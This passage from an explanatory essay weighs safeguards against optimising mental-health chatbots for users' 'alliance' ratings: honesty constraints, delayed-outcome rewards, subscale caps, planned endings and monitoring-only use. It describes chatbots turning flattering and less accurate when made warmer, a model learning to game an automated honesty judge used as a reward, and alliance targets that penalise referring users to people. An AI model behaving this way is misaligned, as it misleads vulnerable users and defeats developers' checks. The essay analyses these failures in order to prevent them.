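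A warmth setting gives users some control, provided they know it might make the chatbot less accurate. When Ibrahim and colleagues used written instructions to make models warmer, accuracy sometimes fell, by up to 14 percentage points in one model when users stated false beliefs. An adult may reasonably want encouragement rather than criticism the night before an interview. It is much harder to defend a setting that also makes the chatbot less likely to correct a dangerous idea about medicine, so the setting should change the tone and the amount of criticism but not factual accuracy.

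The timing of that choice also matters. In the study by Vecchione and colleagues, one person who had drifted into personal conversations noticed the change only after wondering why a conversation had been so upsetting. Someone who chooses a warm chatbot while drafting an email hasn't agreed to have a confidant. The chatbot could offer the choice again when conversations regularly become personal, along with an easy way to limit it to practical tasks.

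A user's freedom to stop using a chatbot depends on their alternatives as well as on the software. Vecchione and colleagues describe weak mechanisms for disengaging from chatbots, but they also describe participants who worried about their use and continued because they had nowhere else to go. These participants need affordable help from people, and a chatbot that doesn't discourage them from looking for it. Making the chatbot less likeable would not make them freer to leave.

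Tuning a model for alliance does not necessarily lengthen conversations. In *Preference Tree Optimization*, the average simulated session shortened from about 44 turns to 34. But one of the alliance statements rewards the therapist for taking charge of the conversation, which fits poorly with a style of counselling that is supposed to let the client lead.

An alliance target can also penalize a chatbot for referring users to people. Suppose nine users each rate their alliance with a chatbot at 3.5 and a tenth rates it at 4.5, for an average of 3.6. The chatbot helps the tenth user find a good therapist, and that user stops using it. The average then falls to 3.5, even though the referral was the most useful thing the chatbot did.

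### Comparing the safeguards

| Safeguard | What it helps to prevent | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty as a constraint | Gains in alliance from agreeing with false or harmful claims | Long conversations to test, and a separate check for coldness |
| Delayed outcomes | Rewarding pleasant sessions that lead nowhere | Weeks of waiting, and little information about which replies helped |
| Subscale limits | A high bond score hiding poor task or goal scores | Longer questionnaires, and less credit for real improvements in the bond |
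| Planned endings | Use that continues only because nobody suggests stopping | Possible loss of support for people with no alternative |
| Alliance for monitoring only | Training directly on users' approval | The loss of a cheap training signal |

Treating honesty as a constraint can lead a developer to choose a different version of a chatbot than adding honesty to the score would. Suppose one version has an alliance score of 3.8 and fails 8% of honesty tests, while another scores 4.2 and fails 20%. If the developer subtracts 0.02 points for each percentage point of failures, the results are 3.64 and 3.80, so the less honest version ranks higher. A rule that no version may fail more than 10% would exclude it, however much users liked it. According to Vecchione and colleagues, OpenAI acknowledged after withdrawing an overly flattering update in April 2025 that it had not treated the problem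 as a reason to block the launch, as a constraint would have required.

The honesty tests should stay out of the training data. Pulipaka and colleagues warn against using their automated judge as a reward, because a model would learn to match how the judge applies the rules. Their conversations are also too short to show whether a chatbot would give in after a month. For training, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or using examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as skilled therapists' replies.

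Delayed outcomes are the training target closest to what the alliance is meant to achieve. A developer could reward a conversation according to whether the user was less distressed six weeks later, or had reached a goal they wrote down at the start. *Preference Tree Optimization* applies the same idea over a few minutes by looking five messages ahead. The best model trained with this look-ahead had a higher alliance score than the best one trained without it (3.78 compared with 3.59). Over six weeks, other events in a user's life can also affect the outcome, and many users will not answer the final questionnaire. Rewarding only lower distress could also train a chatbot to make people content with a bad situation, so the reward should also depend on the user's own goal.

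Subscale limits are much easier to introduce. If the developer caps the bond score at 4.0, the flattering agent in the example above has a total of 3.4 and the challenging one still has 3.6. Requiring a task score of at least 3.3 would exclude the flattering agent. But limits work only if users distinguish the bond from the work, and they don't help if flattery raises all three scores.

A planned ending could be a review after six sessions, or when the user reaches their goal, in which the chatbot suggests that they stop, set a new goal or talk to someone else. Users should be free to keep going, since some have no other support. Companies that earn more when people stay have a reason to leave the review out, so someone outside the product team should check that it works.

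For most teams, the safest option is to keep alliance scores out of training and use them to decide which conversations to read. A sudden fall may indicate a rupture, and a rising bond score with a falling task score is a reason to check for flattery. This option also rules out using alliance scores to choose between versions. A team that builds ten versions and releases the one with the highest alliance score has tuned the chatbot for alliance, even if no model was trained on the ratings.
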